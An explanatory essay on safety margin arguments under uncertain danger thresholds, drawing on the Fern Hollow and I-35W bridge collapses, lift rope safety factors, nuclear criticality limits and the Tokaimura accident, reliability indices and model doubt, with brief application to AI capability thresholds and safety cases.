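# Safety margins when the danger threshold is uncertain

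## What a margin argument claims

A safety margin is the gap between the load a structure carries and the load at which it would fail. Engineers leave such gaps in bridges, lifts and aircraft because they know neither number exactly. The case that a bridge is safe usually rests on the steel being able to hold much more than the traffic weighs, with a difference large enough to cover the errors in both figures. People use the same kind of argument wherever a harmful quantity has to stay below some level. Toxicologists use it for doses and nuclear engineers for quantities of uranium, and AI companies have more recently begun to use it for the capabilities of their systems.

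An argument of this kind supported the use of the Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh. In 2014 engineers lowered its load rating, the weight of vehicle it could safely carry, to 26 tons, and the bridge stayed open. On January 28, 2022, with a bus and four other vehicles on it, the 447-foot bridge fell about 100 feet into a park. In *Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge, Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, January 28, 2022* (2024), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, traced the collapse to a steel plate on the southwest leg, which had corroded for years while the city failed to act on repeated repair recommendations. The board did not list an overweight vehicle among the causes.

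With a correct load rating, the Fern Hollow Bridge would have been closed before it fell. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Maintenance and Oversight Failures Led to 2022 Pittsburgh Bridge Collapse* (2024) describes three mistakes in the rating calculation. The engineers overestimated the bridge's strength because they accounted incorrectly for holes and lost steel in the legs and used a wrong factor for how well the legs resist buckling. They also underestimated its load by assuming too little asphalt on the deck. The design called for 3 inches of asphalt, but investigators measured between 4.75 and 6.6 inches in the wreckage. According to Roads & Bridges' *NTSB blames Fern Hollow Bridge collapse on city, state and feds*, a board engineer said that a correct calculation would have given a rating of less than 3 tons.

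### The premises

Write T for the estimated level at which serious harm becomes possible and Q for the estimated quantity (for the bridge, the weight bearing on the leg). The argument then has four premises:

1. The danger threshold is at least T.
2. The quantity is at most Q.
3. Q lies below T by enough to cover the errors in both.
4. All of this holds in actual use, and for the whole period claimed.

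The conclusion is that the quantity stays below the danger threshold.

It may look as if the premise about errors is redundant. If the threshold really is at least T and the quantity really is at most Q, then any Q below T will do, and a gap of one kilogram is as good as a gap of fifty tons. That would be right if somebody had handed us the two bounds with a guarantee. In practice both come out of calculations and tests, which can be wrong. If the estimate of the threshold could be too high by as much as *a*, and the estimate of the quantity too low by as much as *b*, the argument needs

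T − Q > a + b.

Suppose an engineer calculates that a bridge leg fails at 100 tons and carries 60. The strength estimate could be 15 tons too high and the load estimate 10 tons too low, so even at worst, the leg carries 70 tons and can hold 85. The engineer then learns that the paving records are unreliable and the load estimate could be off by 30 tons. The margin is still 40 tons, but the possible errors now add up to 45. The leg may still be sound, but the engineer can no longer use the margin to argue that it is, and needs either better records or less weight on the bridge.

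Adding the two errors together allows for cases where they don't partly cancel. The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis, which collapsed in August 2007 and killed 13 people, was one such case. MPR News reported in *NTSB final report* (2008) that investigators blamed both the bridge's strength and the load on it. The gusset plates, the steel sheets that join the beams, were too weak from the start, and the deck carried two inches of pavement added in the 1990s plus 270 tons of construction equipment and materials.

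The premise about actual use and time needs separate attention because a margin that exists when it is calculated can be gone ten years later. At Fern Hollow, corrosion lowered the threshold year by year, and at some point extra asphalt raised the load. The city's paving records were so poor that the NTSB could not determine how long the surface had been too thick. A margin argument therefore needs an expiry date, or at least a list of the changes that would void it.

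### Limits, trigger levels and danger thresholds

Suppose a lift's ropes would break if 16,000 kilograms hung from them. That weight is the *danger threshold*, the level at which serious harm becomes possible, whether or not anyone knows where it lies. Engineers set a *limit*, a lower level that operators must not exceed, so that the load never gets near the threshold. To get the limit, they divide an estimate of the threshold by a fixed number called a *safety factor*. *Suspension and safety gear*, part of a code of practice for lifts, sets a safety factor of at least 8 for suspension ropes. Dividing by 8 allows 2,000 kilograms in total. If the car and ropes weigh 1,000 kilograms, the limit for passengers is the remaining 1,000, and the notice in the car will state this figure.

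The *margin* is the distance between the estimated quantity and the estimated danger threshold, expressed as a difference or a ratio. With a full car it is 14,000 kilograms, or a ratio of 8; with an empty car the ratio is 16. The safety factor is a rule set in advance, so it stays at 8 even if the load changes or the ropes rust.

Finally, suppose the owner decides that whenever the load sensor records more than 900 kilograms of passengers, a mechanic must inspect the ropes within a week. The 900-kilogram limit is a *trigger level*, a level that a company or regulator chooses in advance and at which extra safeguards are required.

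These three levels are easy to confuse, and the lift example shows the consequences. One morning, 1,150 kilograms of passengers exceed the limit without harm. This is expected, since one of the basic assumptions that ISO (2004), the international standards body, lists for lift safety is that operation stays safe up to 125 percent of the rated load. Somebody who mistook the limit for the danger threshold might conclude that the engineers' warning was false and load the car a bit more next time. If rust then weakens the ropes until they would break at 1,800 kilograms, a car with 850 kilograms of passengers, weighing 1,850 in all, will break them, even though the sensor never recorded the 900 kilograms that would have triggered an inspection. The owner chose that trigger level on the assumption that the ropes were sound, and it does not affect the load at which they break.

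Fern Hollow had much the same history. A rating below 3 tons would have closed the bridge, and the rating on file was 26.

In writing about AI, the common term *capability threshold* can mean either a trigger level or something close to a danger threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) uses it for a trigger level, a predefined level of model capability at which developers deem additional safety measures necessary. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses it for the level at which access to a model would significantly enhance someone's ability to cause severe harm. That is much closer to a danger threshold, yet the paper also proposes that these levels trigger mitigations. If the same level serves as both trigger and danger threshold, safeguards are required only when the danger begins, which leaves no margin. *Intolerable Risk Threshold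 Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) avoids this by advising developers to set the threshold at about the point where the increase in risk is "substantial", which leaves some margin before it becomes "severe".

A margin argument usually sits inside a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, so the system counts as unsafe until the argument is persuasive. The paper's illustrative safety case for an AI system aims to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more below one in ten million. Its scope includes a buffer for the improvement expected over one year from better prompting and better software around the model,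 and for a certain amount of further training. Once gains exceed the buffer, the developer has to write a new safety case.

Buhl and colleagues add a requirement that bears directly on trigger levels. A developer's safety case must explain why a system below the thresholds in the company's own policy is safe enough to deploy, not just show that the system falls below them.

### Natural variation and lack of knowledge

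The errors that a margin has to cover come from two sources, natural variation and lack of knowledge, which engineers call aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Natural variation is scatter in the thing itself. For example, gusts of wind differ, traffic differs from one morning to the next, and two ropes off the same reel break at slightly different loads. Lack of knowledge arises when the analyst has too few measurements or too simple a model. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that more data can reduce lack of knowledge but not natural variation.

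The worked example is a structure whose strength averages 50 units, with a standard deviation of 10, under a load that averages 20 units, with a standard deviation of 4. Strength and load each follow a bell curve. If those four figures are exactly right, the load has about a 0.27 percent chance of exceeding the strength, due entirely to natural variation.

But suppose the engineers estimated the average strength from a handful of samples, and the true average is 40, not 50. The same formula then gives a risk of about 3.2 percent, roughly twelve times as high. Testing more samples would help them find out which average is right. Even if it is 50, however, more testing would not reduce the risk below 0.27 percent, because individual specimens would still vary in strength. To reduce it further, the engineers would have to make a physical change, such as using thicker steel or fitting a sensor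 that keeps an overloaded lift from starting.

Another reason to separate natural variation from error in a bridge's rating is that loads change from day to day, while the error stays the same. A bridge that meets a freak load once in a thousand days is fine on most days, but a mistaken rating is wrong every day, for every vehicle that crosses. So an engineer's 90 percent confidence in a calculation doesn't mean that the bridge is strong enough on nine days out of ten.

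The boundary between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty can shift with the modeller. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) classes an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory if not. For example, an analyst with only old records would treat the asphalt thickness at Fern Hollow as something that varies from bridge to bridge, but one with the right instrument could measure it on this bridge. The NTSB noted that engineers can check the thickness without damaging the deck. When someone attributes an uncertainty to chance, it is therefore worth asking whether anyone has tried to measure the quantity involved.

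### Exact, uncertain and missing thresholds

The claim that the danger threshold is at least T is harder to support for some kinds of threshold than for others. Sometimes theory gives the exact threshold, as with a nuclear chain reaction, which sustains itself once each fission leads, on average, to one more. More often a threshold exists but nobody knows exactly where it is. The corroded leg at Fern Hollow, for example, had a definite breaking load that the rating did not reflect. There may also be no sharp threshold, as with driving speed, where each extra mile an hour makes a fatal crash a little more likely.

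When theory supplies the threshold, the margin only has to cover errors in the quantity. If the threshold is also uncertain, the margin has to cover errors in both, as it does when a toxicologist infers a safe human dose from animal tests. If harm rises smoothly, there is no threshold T to discover. Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and T becomes the level at which the risk exceeds that amount. The argument can still hold, but one of its premises now contains a value judgement, so a critic can accept every measurement and still reject the conclusion.

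Nobody has an exact threshold for AI capabilities. Whether a sharp one exists is an open question, and some recent work does not depend on one. For misuse risks, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) derives capability thresholds from expected harm. It proposes a minimum threshold for cyber risk but acknowledges that important quantitative uncertainties remain. The data on biological risk are scarcer and lack a key input, expert estimates of how much an AI system helps at each stage of an attack.

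### Why AI developers argue this way

AI developers adopted margin arguments largely because they were able to make them. Developers cannot stage a catastrophe to see whether a model could cause one. They also cannot work out the answer from a design, because they discover what these systems can do after training them, whereas an aircraft's builders work from a specification, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. But they can set the model tasks and see where it fails. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, expected companies to rely first on the claim that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe (an inability argument), and to turn to other arguments as systems grew more powerful. They judged the tests behind that claim to be practical already, and wanted developers to show a margin of safety,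 meaning that the system is far from having the dangerous capability. Company policies took a similar shape, and by mid-2024 three frontier developers had published policies with capability thresholds, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Regulation now encourages the same approach. Signatories to the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, commit to a framework for ensuring that the systemic risks from their models are acceptable, and it is hard to see how a company could show that without saying how much risk would be too much.

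## Setting a limit when the threshold is known exactly

Nuclear criticality safety aims to prevent accidental chain reactions in uranium and plutonium, mostly in fuel factories and storage facilities. Theory gives the danger threshold exactly, so in the inequality T − Q > a + b, *a* is zero and only *b*, the error in the estimated quantity, remains. Analysts still commonly add a margin of 5 percent on top of all the errors they have measured.

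### The threshold in k and in kilograms

When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it usually releases two or three neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, some are absorbed by nuclei that don't split, and some escape through the surface of the material. The *neutron multiplication factor*, k, is the ratio of neutrons produced to neutrons lost through absorption and leakage. In *Upper Subcritical Calculations Based on Correlated Data*, Sobes, Rearden and colleagues take this definition from US regulations. If k is 0.9, a thousand neutrons become 900 in the next generation and about 5 after fifty generations. If k is 1.1, they become more than 117,000 after fifty generations. If k is exactly 1, each generation is the same size as the last and the reaction sustains itself. Engineers call this state critical, and any state with a lower k subcritical.

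The threshold of 1 therefore follows from the definition of k, and nobody had to measure it. The critical mass in kilograms, however, depends on the enrichment (the share of the uranium that is uranium-235), the shape of the container, and whatever surrounds the container and scatters neutrons back. A flat tank, for example, loses more neutrons than a round one. The critical mass also depends on water, which slows neutrons and makes them more likely to split a nucleus.

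An analyst who sets limits in kilograms can weigh the uranium almost perfectly but doesn't know the threshold exactly, and would need a probability for each value it might take. If the limit is set in k instead, the threshold is exact, but k has to be calculated by computer. Using k moves the ignorance about the uranium from the threshold to the calculation, where experiments can expose it, but doesn't remove any of it.

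The choice also has a drawback, because k alone doesn't show how easily a system could become critical. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses fuel factories, gives two examples in guidance issued with its *Notice of Availability of Interim Staff Guidance Documents For Fuel Cycle Facilities* (2006). A vessel of dry uranium oxide powder can have a k far below 1 but go critical if water is added. Natural uranium in ordinary water can have a k close to 1 but will never exceed it. The NRC therefore distinguishes the margin in k from the margin in physical units, such as kilograms or centimetres. A factory needs both margins, since its operators can't see k.

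### From critical experiments to a limit

The *upper subcritical limit* is the highest calculated k that an analyst may accept as safe. It has to be low enough that a system with a calculated k below it is actually subcritical. The NRC's *Guide for Validation of Nuclear Criticality Safety Calculational Methodology* (2001) describes a procedure for finding it, though licensees may use others.

The analyst first describes the operation, including what could plausibly go wrong, and then looks for similar critical experiments. In these documented experiments, an assembly was brought to the critical state or very near it. An international handbook collects peer-reviewed examples. The guide has a table showing how closely the experiments should match the operation. The fissile element has to be the same. If the operation uses uranium enriched to 90 percent, the enrichment in the experiments may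 range from 80 to 100 percent. The ratio of hydrogen in the fuel to fissile atoms should agree within 20 percent, and the neutrons should have similar energies. An analyst with fewer than ten experiments has to justify relying on so few.

Next the analyst models each experiment with the same program and nuclear data that the factory will use for its own equipment. Many of these programs simulate large numbers of random neutron paths and count the results. Each experiment was critical, so its true k was 1, and a calculated value of 0.995 has an error of −0.005. The average error over the set is the *bias*, the systematic difference between the calculated and true values. Nobody knows the true k of the factory's own equipment, so the analyst has to assume that the program's error there is similar to its error on the experiments.

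The size of the bias depends on the program, the data and the type of material. Dranga and Masala (2011), in *Validation of KENO V.a*, modelled 63 experiments with highly enriched uranium. For those with fast neutrons, the average k was 0.9961 with an older library of nuclear data and 0.9996 with a newer one, supplied with a later release of the software. The bias for the same experiments thus shrank from −0.0039 to −0.0004. A factory that changes its software therefore has to repeat the validation.

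An average can also hide errors that vary with the mixture. The NRC guide works through 25 sample results with a weighted average of 0.99983, which suggests that the program has almost no bias. But all eight results for the mixtures with the least hydrogen were above 1, as high as 1.0128, while the two for the mixtures with the most hydrogen were 0.9881 and 0.9856. The program therefore underestimates k by more than 0.01 for a factory solution with that much hydrogen, but overestimates for other mixtures offset this in the average. The guide's remedy is to fit a line through the results and let the limit vary with the hydrogen ratio. In the example, the limit is 0.9558 at the low end of the hydrogen range and 0.9315 at the high end.

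If the program overestimates k on average, correcting for this favourable bias would raise the limit. The NRC doesn't allow that credit, so the analyst has to enter a bias of zero. According to the draft guidance published with the NRC's *Notice of Availability of Draft Interim Staff Guidance Document* (2006), analysts would otherwise be relaxing the limit without clearly understanding why the error occurs. For example, two errors might cancel in the experiments but add up in the factory. The rule is deliberately cautious because wrongly refusing the credit reduces a factory's capacity somewhat, while wrongly granting it could cause a chain reaction.

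The analyst then subtracts an allowance for the uncertainty in the bias and a further margin for errors that the experiments may not have revealed:

limit = 1 + bias − bias uncertainty − further margin.

With a bias of −0.005, a bias uncertainty of 0.008 and a further margin of 0.05, the limit is

1 − 0.005 − 0.008 − 0.05 = 0.937.

Suppose the program gives a k of 0.920 for a storage tank. Because the simulation is random, the result has a standard error, here 0.002. Under the NRC guide, the analyst adds two standard errors to k before comparing it with the limit of 0.937. The total is 0.924, so the tank passes. A tank with a calculated k of 0.934 would fail, because adding two standard errors gives 0.938.

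Finally, the analyst records the range of conditions that the experiments covered, which the guide calls the area of applicability. The limit of 0.937 holds only for those materials, enrichments and neutron energies, and for the program as tested. The program can still calculate a k of 0.920 outside that range, but the experiments don't establish whether that value is safe.

### Tolerance limits and the 59 samples

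The allowance for bias uncertainty has to cover more than the error in an average, because a program could be right on average and still be badly wrong about one tank. The NRC guide calls for a *tolerance limit*, a value above which a stated share of all results should lie, with a stated confidence. The usual choice is 95/95, meaning 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of all results lie above the limit. The 95 percent share accounts for the spread of the results, and the 95 percent confidence accounts for the analyst having seen only a sample. If a hundred analysts each drew their own random sample and set a limit this way, about 95 of them would get a limit that at least 95 percent of all results lie above.

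If the results followed a bell curve with an exactly known mean and standard deviation, the limit would be 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. When the analyst has only a sample, the limit has to be lower. The guide multiplies the sample's standard deviation by 2.911 for ten experiments, 2.292 for 25 and 2.065 for 50. Twenty-five experiments with a standard deviation of 0.0035 would give the 0.008 in the illustration.

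Results that don't follow a bell curve need a different method. One that works for any distribution is to collect 59 results and take the smallest as the limit. Let L be the value that 5 percent of the population lies below. Each randomly drawn result has a 95 percent chance of landing above L, so the chance that all 59 do is 0.95 to the power 59, or about 0.0485. We can therefore be just over 95 percent confident that the smallest result is below L, which means at least 95 percent of the population lies above that result. With 58 results, the chance that all of them land above L is 0.0510, slightly more than the 0.05 that 95 percent confidence allows.

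Few analysts have 59 good experiments. With 25, the same formula gives a confidence of only 72 percent, and the guide adds a penalty of 0.02. In the sample data the smallest result is 0.9848. Subtracting that result's uncertainty of 0.0051 and the penalty leaves 0.9597 before the further margin, compared with 0.9756 under the bell-curve method. The difference of 0.016 is large by the standards of this field, and it depends on a narrow pass in the test for a bell curve. The 25 results scored 0.9182 and needed 0.918. With a weighted average in place of the plain one, they would have scored 0.9177 and failed.

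Both methods also assume that the critical experiments are drawn at random from one population. In practice, an analyst chooses them for their resemblance to the case at hand, so the "population" depends partly on the analyst's choices. *Comparative Analysis of Standard and Advanced USL Methodologies for Nuclear Criticality Safety*, by Seo, Abdel-Khalik and colleagues, contrasts these experiments with fuel pellets from a factory line, where a well-defined process produces every pellet and an inspector can pick 59 at random.

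Seo and colleagues tested how much this matters in a simplified model where they knew the true bias. The program underestimated k by 0.0144 for the application but by only 0.0064 on average across 40 simulated experiments. The bell-curve method, set to 95 percent, gave an allowance of 0.0152, which had only a 76 percent chance of covering the error. They used a multiplier of 1.65, as though 40 experiments gave the exact mean and spread. The guide's multiplier for 40 experiments, 2.126, would have given an allowance of about 0.0177, which would almost certainly have covered the error. But that would have been luck, because the larger multiplier corrects for a small sample, not an unrepresentative one.

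The experiments may also not be independent. Experimenters often perform a series at one facility with the same materials and instruments, so a single faulty measurement can shift all of the results together. When Sobes and colleagues assumed, for illustration, that 30 real experiments shared 10 percent of their uncertainty, the limit fell by 0.0045 on average. Nobody had measured how much uncertainty these experiments actually shared, and estimates for similar sets ranged from almost nothing to 80 percent. Dranga and Masala lacked this information for their own experiments, so they cautiously did not lower their uncertainty estimate to reflect the number of experiments.

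### What the further margin is for

The NRC describes the further margin as an allowance for errors in calculating k that are unknown, or hard to identify or quantify. It covers *model doubt*, the chance that the method used to make the estimate is wrong. The guidance lists several names for this margin, including "administrative margin" and "arbitrary margin".

The margin is only partly arbitrary. The NRC's 2006 guidance sets a floor of 0.02, based on known sources of error. Physicists generally know the underlying nuclear data no better than to within 1 or 2 percent, and validation studies regularly find biases and scatter of a few percent. Users have also found errors in established programs that shifted k by 1 or 2 percent, including one the NRC reported in 2005 in a widely used program. The NRC concedes that larger undiscovered errors are possible.

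For ordinary factories handling low-enriched uranium, the usual margin is 0.05. According to the draft, reviewers should accept it if the validation meets industry guidelines, enough similar experiments exist and the process involves nothing new to the industry. A licensee who wants a smaller margin has to justify it, for example by showing that the model is deliberately pessimistic because it leaves out steel that would absorb neutrons. The reviewer should count only pessimism beyond manufacturing tolerances and plausible variations in the process, and only if something such as a licence condition guarantees that it will last. Experiments almost identical to the factory's equipment or independent evidence that the system is subcritical can also justify a smaller margin. Both are available for a finished fuel assembly, because its form is fixed and the industry has studied it for decades.

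The NRC won't accept a purely statistical justification for the margin. Some licensees had calculated the limit with two statistical formulas, one with their chosen margin and one with no explicit margin, and argued that the margin was adequate because the first formula gave the lower limit. The draft tells reviewers to reject this argument because both formulas may leave out an error in calculating k. Even an excellent validation doesn't remove the need for a further margin, because the statistics describe the program's errors on the experiments, and the margin is meant to cover errors that the experiments didn't reveal.

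Licensees have a reason to want smaller margins, which let a factory store and process more. The NRC noted in 2006 that interest in smaller margins was growing just as better computers were making models more realistic. Crude models tend to overestimate the danger, which provides a hidden margin. A factory that refines its model loses that margin and may ask to reduce the visible one at the same time.

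The NRC's documents disagree about whether the margin should cover loose control of the manufacturing process. In the 2001 guide, the margin depends partly on how tightly the factory controls its process, so a container with loose dimensions would need a larger one. The 2006 draft calls this a common misunderstanding and reserves the margin for errors in the calculation. The later view is easier to defend, because if one margin has to cover both a faulty program and a careless operator, nobody can tell whether it is large enough for either.

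### When similar experiments are scarce

New types of reactor and fuel often have few critical experiments that resemble them. The NRC guide allows the analyst to extend the range of conditions with a sensitivity study, which changes one feature at a time and tracks the effect on the calculated k. For example, if the experiments used one uranium solution and the factory uses another, the analyst models both and sees how much k differs. The extension requires an additional margin, which is 0.03 in one of the guide's examples. If the conditions are more than about 10 percent outside the tested range, the analyst should find more experiments. The 2006 draft adds that judgement alone can't support such an extension, because the uncertainty grows with the distance from the data.

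Perfetti and Rearden (2019) similarly say that an analyst without closely similar experiments has to show the regulator that the effect of the model's limitations is well understood, and often has to add margin too. They tested three methods for such cases. One of them, TSURFER, uses the available experiments to estimate the errors in the nuclear data, then calculates how those errors would affect k in the new system. It can use less similar experiments because it doesn't assume that their bias applies unchanged to the new system.

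Seo and colleagues tested the same method on 62 uranium experiments, predicting the bias of each from the other 61. With a further margin of 0.005, the total allowance covered the true error in every case but one. In that case the program had underestimated k by about 0.01, probably because of a mistake in the model, and the method can correct only errors that come from the nuclear data. The NRC's floor of 0.02 would have covered the error. All of these repairs need at least a few experiments at the threshold, and no such experiments exist for AI.

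### The Tokaimura accident

On September 30, 1999, workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, poured about 16.6 kilograms of uranium, dissolved in acid, into a tank with a limit of 2.4 kilograms. According to an account published by the NRC, they added seven batches where the rules allowed one. The solution went critical. La Radioactivité's *Tokaimura accident* reports that two workers died.

The limit was sound. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Tokaimura Criticality Accident 1999*, the tank went critical when it held about 40 litres of solution containing about 16 kilograms of uranium. The 2.4-kilogram limit was less than a sixth of that, a larger margin than many bridges have. But the premise that the quantity is at most Q was false. The workers put in 16.6 kilograms, 6.9 times the permitted mass, so the calculation of k for 2.4 kilograms did not apply.

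The plant had earlier mixed its solutions in columns of safe geometry, a shape from which so many neutrons escape that a chain reaction can't sustain itself. According to France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, the procedure changed in steps. The operator's own safety group approved two of the changes, one of which extended the practice of dissolving uranium in buckets. The last change replaced the columns with a wider tank with a stirrer, which made it easier to mix different batches. The tank's shape didn't give the same protection, so it was safe only if workers kept to the limit of one batch, and they were using it to mix several.

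The workers had no good reason to suspect danger. They had followed the same procedure many times, but with uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, which has a much higher danger threshold than this batch, enriched to 18.8 percent. The World Nuclear Association reports that they did not understand what the difference meant for criticality. EHS Today's *Human Error Causes Japan Nuclear Accident* (1999) reported that a fact-finding mission from the International Atomic Energy Agency blamed human error and serious breaches of safety principles.

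Increasing the additional margin would hardly have helped, because it would have lowered the permitted mass, which the workers were already ignoring. US rules address the problem differently, by requiring licensees to show that a process stays subcritical under credible abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. But someone has to decide which conditions are credible. An analyst who allowed for a double batch but ruled out seven batches would have calculated k for 4.8 kilograms and quite possibly approved the tank.

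## Calculating the risk when the threshold is uncertain

A criticality analyst knows that the danger threshold is a k of exactly 1, but an engineer assessing a bridge leg has to estimate both the load that would break it and the load it carries. The inequality T − Q > a + b still applies, but it requires a maximum value for each error, and many errors have no maximum, although larger ones are less likely. Structural engineers therefore calculate the chance that the load exceeds the strength and decide whether that chance is small enough.

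### The reliability index

T is the true danger threshold and Q is the true quantity, and nobody knows either exactly. Suppose engineers estimate that a bridge leg carries 60 tons, with a standard deviation of 5 tons, and would break at 100 tons, with a standard deviation of 10 tons.

The leg breaks if Q exceeds T, so T − Q has to stay above zero. JCSS's *Annex C*, written for the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, treats this difference as a random quantity with its own mean and spread. The mean is 100 − 60 = 40 tons. If the errors in T and Q follow bell curves and are independent, the variance of the difference (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of the two variances. The variances add even though Q is subtracted from T, because an error in either can shrink the margin. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives the *reliability index*:

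β = (mean T − mean Q) / √(σT² + σQ²),

where σT and σQ are the two standard deviations. UBC's *Slides on The Basic Reliability Problem* (2024), from the University of British Columbia, credit the index to a 1969 paper by C. A. Cornell. It counts the standard deviations between the expected margin and zero. The risk is the share of a bell curve that lies more than β standard deviations below its mean.

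For the bridge leg, the combined standard deviation is √(100 + 25), or about 11.2 tons, so β is 40/11.2 = 3.58. The risk is about 0.00017, or one in 5,800.

Suppose the engineers know less about the steel, and the standard deviation of T is 20. The best estimates haven't changed, so the margin is still 40 tons. But the combined standard deviation is now 20.6, β is 1.94 and the risk is about 0.026, or one in 38, which is about 150 times as high as before. To bring the risk back to 0.00017, the engineers need a margin of 3.58 × 20.6, or about 74 tons, so the mean of Q has to fall from 60 to about 26 tons.

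Better measurements of the load would barely reduce the risk. Even if the engineers knew that Q was exactly 60, the risk would fall only from 0.026 to 0.023, because T contributes 400 of the 425 units of variance. Testing the steel would be a better use of their money.

The index is easy to misread because the risk falls faster and faster as β rises. A table in Duke University's *Limit State, Reliability Index, and Safety Factors* (2026) gives a risk of one in a thousand for a β of 3.09 and one in a million for a β of 4.75. The UBC slides warn against treating β as a power of ten, which would put the risk for a β of 6 at one in a million instead of about one in a billion.

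Sometimes the engineers are also unsure which mean to enter. JCSS's method is to calculate the risk for each possible value and then average the risks. Suppose the builders used one of two equally likely grades of steel. The mean strength is 100 tons for one and 80 tons for the other, each with a standard deviation of 10 tons. The risks are 0.00017 and 0.037, which average to about 0.018. An engineer who averaged the strengths first and entered 90 tons would get 0.0037, a fifth of the correct figure, because nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility of weaker steel.

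### When one cause affects both estimates

The formula for β assumes that errors in the strength estimate are independent of errors in the load estimate. But a city that neglects a bridge may both let the steel corrode and lose track of how much asphalt its crews have laid, as Pittsburgh did at Fern Hollow. Bridges that are weaker than their records show will then also tend to carry more load than recorded.

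Engineers describe this with a correlation, ρ, which runs from −1 to 1 and is negative if a low T tends to go with a high Q. The standard deviation of the margin becomes

√(σT² + σQ² − 2ρσTσQ).

With the original standard deviations of 10 and 5, a correlation of −0.5 raises the variance from 125 to 175. β falls to 3.02 and the risk rises to about 0.00125, or one in 800, which is seven times the risk with independent errors. At a correlation of −1, the standard deviations add together, much as *a* and *b* do in the inequality, giving a total of 15 and a risk of 0.0038.

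A positive correlation lowers the risk. If the engineers measure both the breaking load and the actual load with a gauge that reads too high, the two errors partly cancel. At a correlation of 0.5 the risk is only about two in a million. But to claim credit for this, an engineer has to show that the errors move together, using records of both errors over many similar bridges. Few people have such records, even in criticality safety. Without evidence, it is safer to claim no credit for a positive correlation and to look hard for causes of a negative one.

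A structure may also be able to fail in several ways. Suppose the leg has ten possible failure modes, such as buckling or a broken weld, each with a risk of 0.00017. JCSS gives simple bounds on the total risk. It is 0.00017 if the same conditions would set off all ten, and 0.0017 if no two can happen together. An engineer who checks only the best-known mode could therefore understate the leg's total risk by a factor of ten.

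### Model doubt

All of these figures depend on the engineer's method being sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk *if the calculation is right*. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report gives P(X | A), the probability of disaster X if the report's argument A is sound. The total risk also includes the chance that the argument is flawed and disaster follows. Suppose the report puts the risk at one in a billion, the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster given a flaw is also one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which is a thousand times the risk stated in the report.

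For the bridge leg the effect is severe. Suppose the engineers think there is a 5 percent chance that their method for estimating strength is wrong, in which case T could lie anywhere from 0 to 100 tons with equal probability. With a load of about 60 tons, the leg would then have a 60 percent chance of breaking. The total risk is

0.95 × 0.00017 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.030.

The risk is now about 3 percent, and more than 99 percent of it comes from doubt about the model. Lowering the load is a poor remedy, because Q would have to be about 2 tons to bring this part of the risk down to 0.1 percent (0.05 × 2/100 = 0.001), and the deck alone would weigh more than that. If the load stays at 60 tons, the engineers have to reduce the chance of a flawed method from one in 20 to about one in 600 to reach the same target.

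There are no good statistics on how often risk assessments are wrong, so Ord and colleagues collect indirect evidence. One analysis of biomedical journals suggested that between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. This is a lower bound on the share of papers with serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital studies imply that staff get 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting them right.

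The errors can also be large. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the bomb produced 15. Their model omitted the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, and those reactions supplied most of the energy. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In a margin argument, their calculation of Q would have been competent but too low by a factor of about two or more.

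A longer argument has more steps where a mistake can occur. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists estimated a risk of less than two in a billion a year that it would produce a form of matter able to destroy the Earth. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed. We could then infer very little about the actual risk from the estimate of two in a billion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, for which a physicist had mentioned odds below 10⁻⁴⁰.

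Ord and colleagues argue that when the calculated risk is very small, almost any other value is larger. Allowing for a flaw in the method therefore tends to raise the risk, even if the flaw could just as well mean that T is higher than the engineers think. If a flawed method leaves the bridge's T anywhere from 0 to 200 tons, half of the possibilities are above the original estimate, but the risk is still 1.5 percent.

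The numbers themselves are harder to justify. The 5 percent matters, but so does the 60 percent chance of failure if the method is flawed. If that chance were one in a thousand, as in the report's example, model doubt would add only 0.00005 to the bridge's risk. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* objects in general to assigning sizeable probabilities to strong and implausible claims without extensive argument. The objection has more force against the claim that a collider could destroy the Earth than against the claim that a bridge could fail, since bridges do collapse, sometimes after a faulty calculation. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough and disputed probabilities because a decision often can't wait, and doing nothing is also a choice. Both points are fair, and together they suggest that engineers estimating model doubt should name the ways the method could fail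 and say roughly where T would lie in each case.

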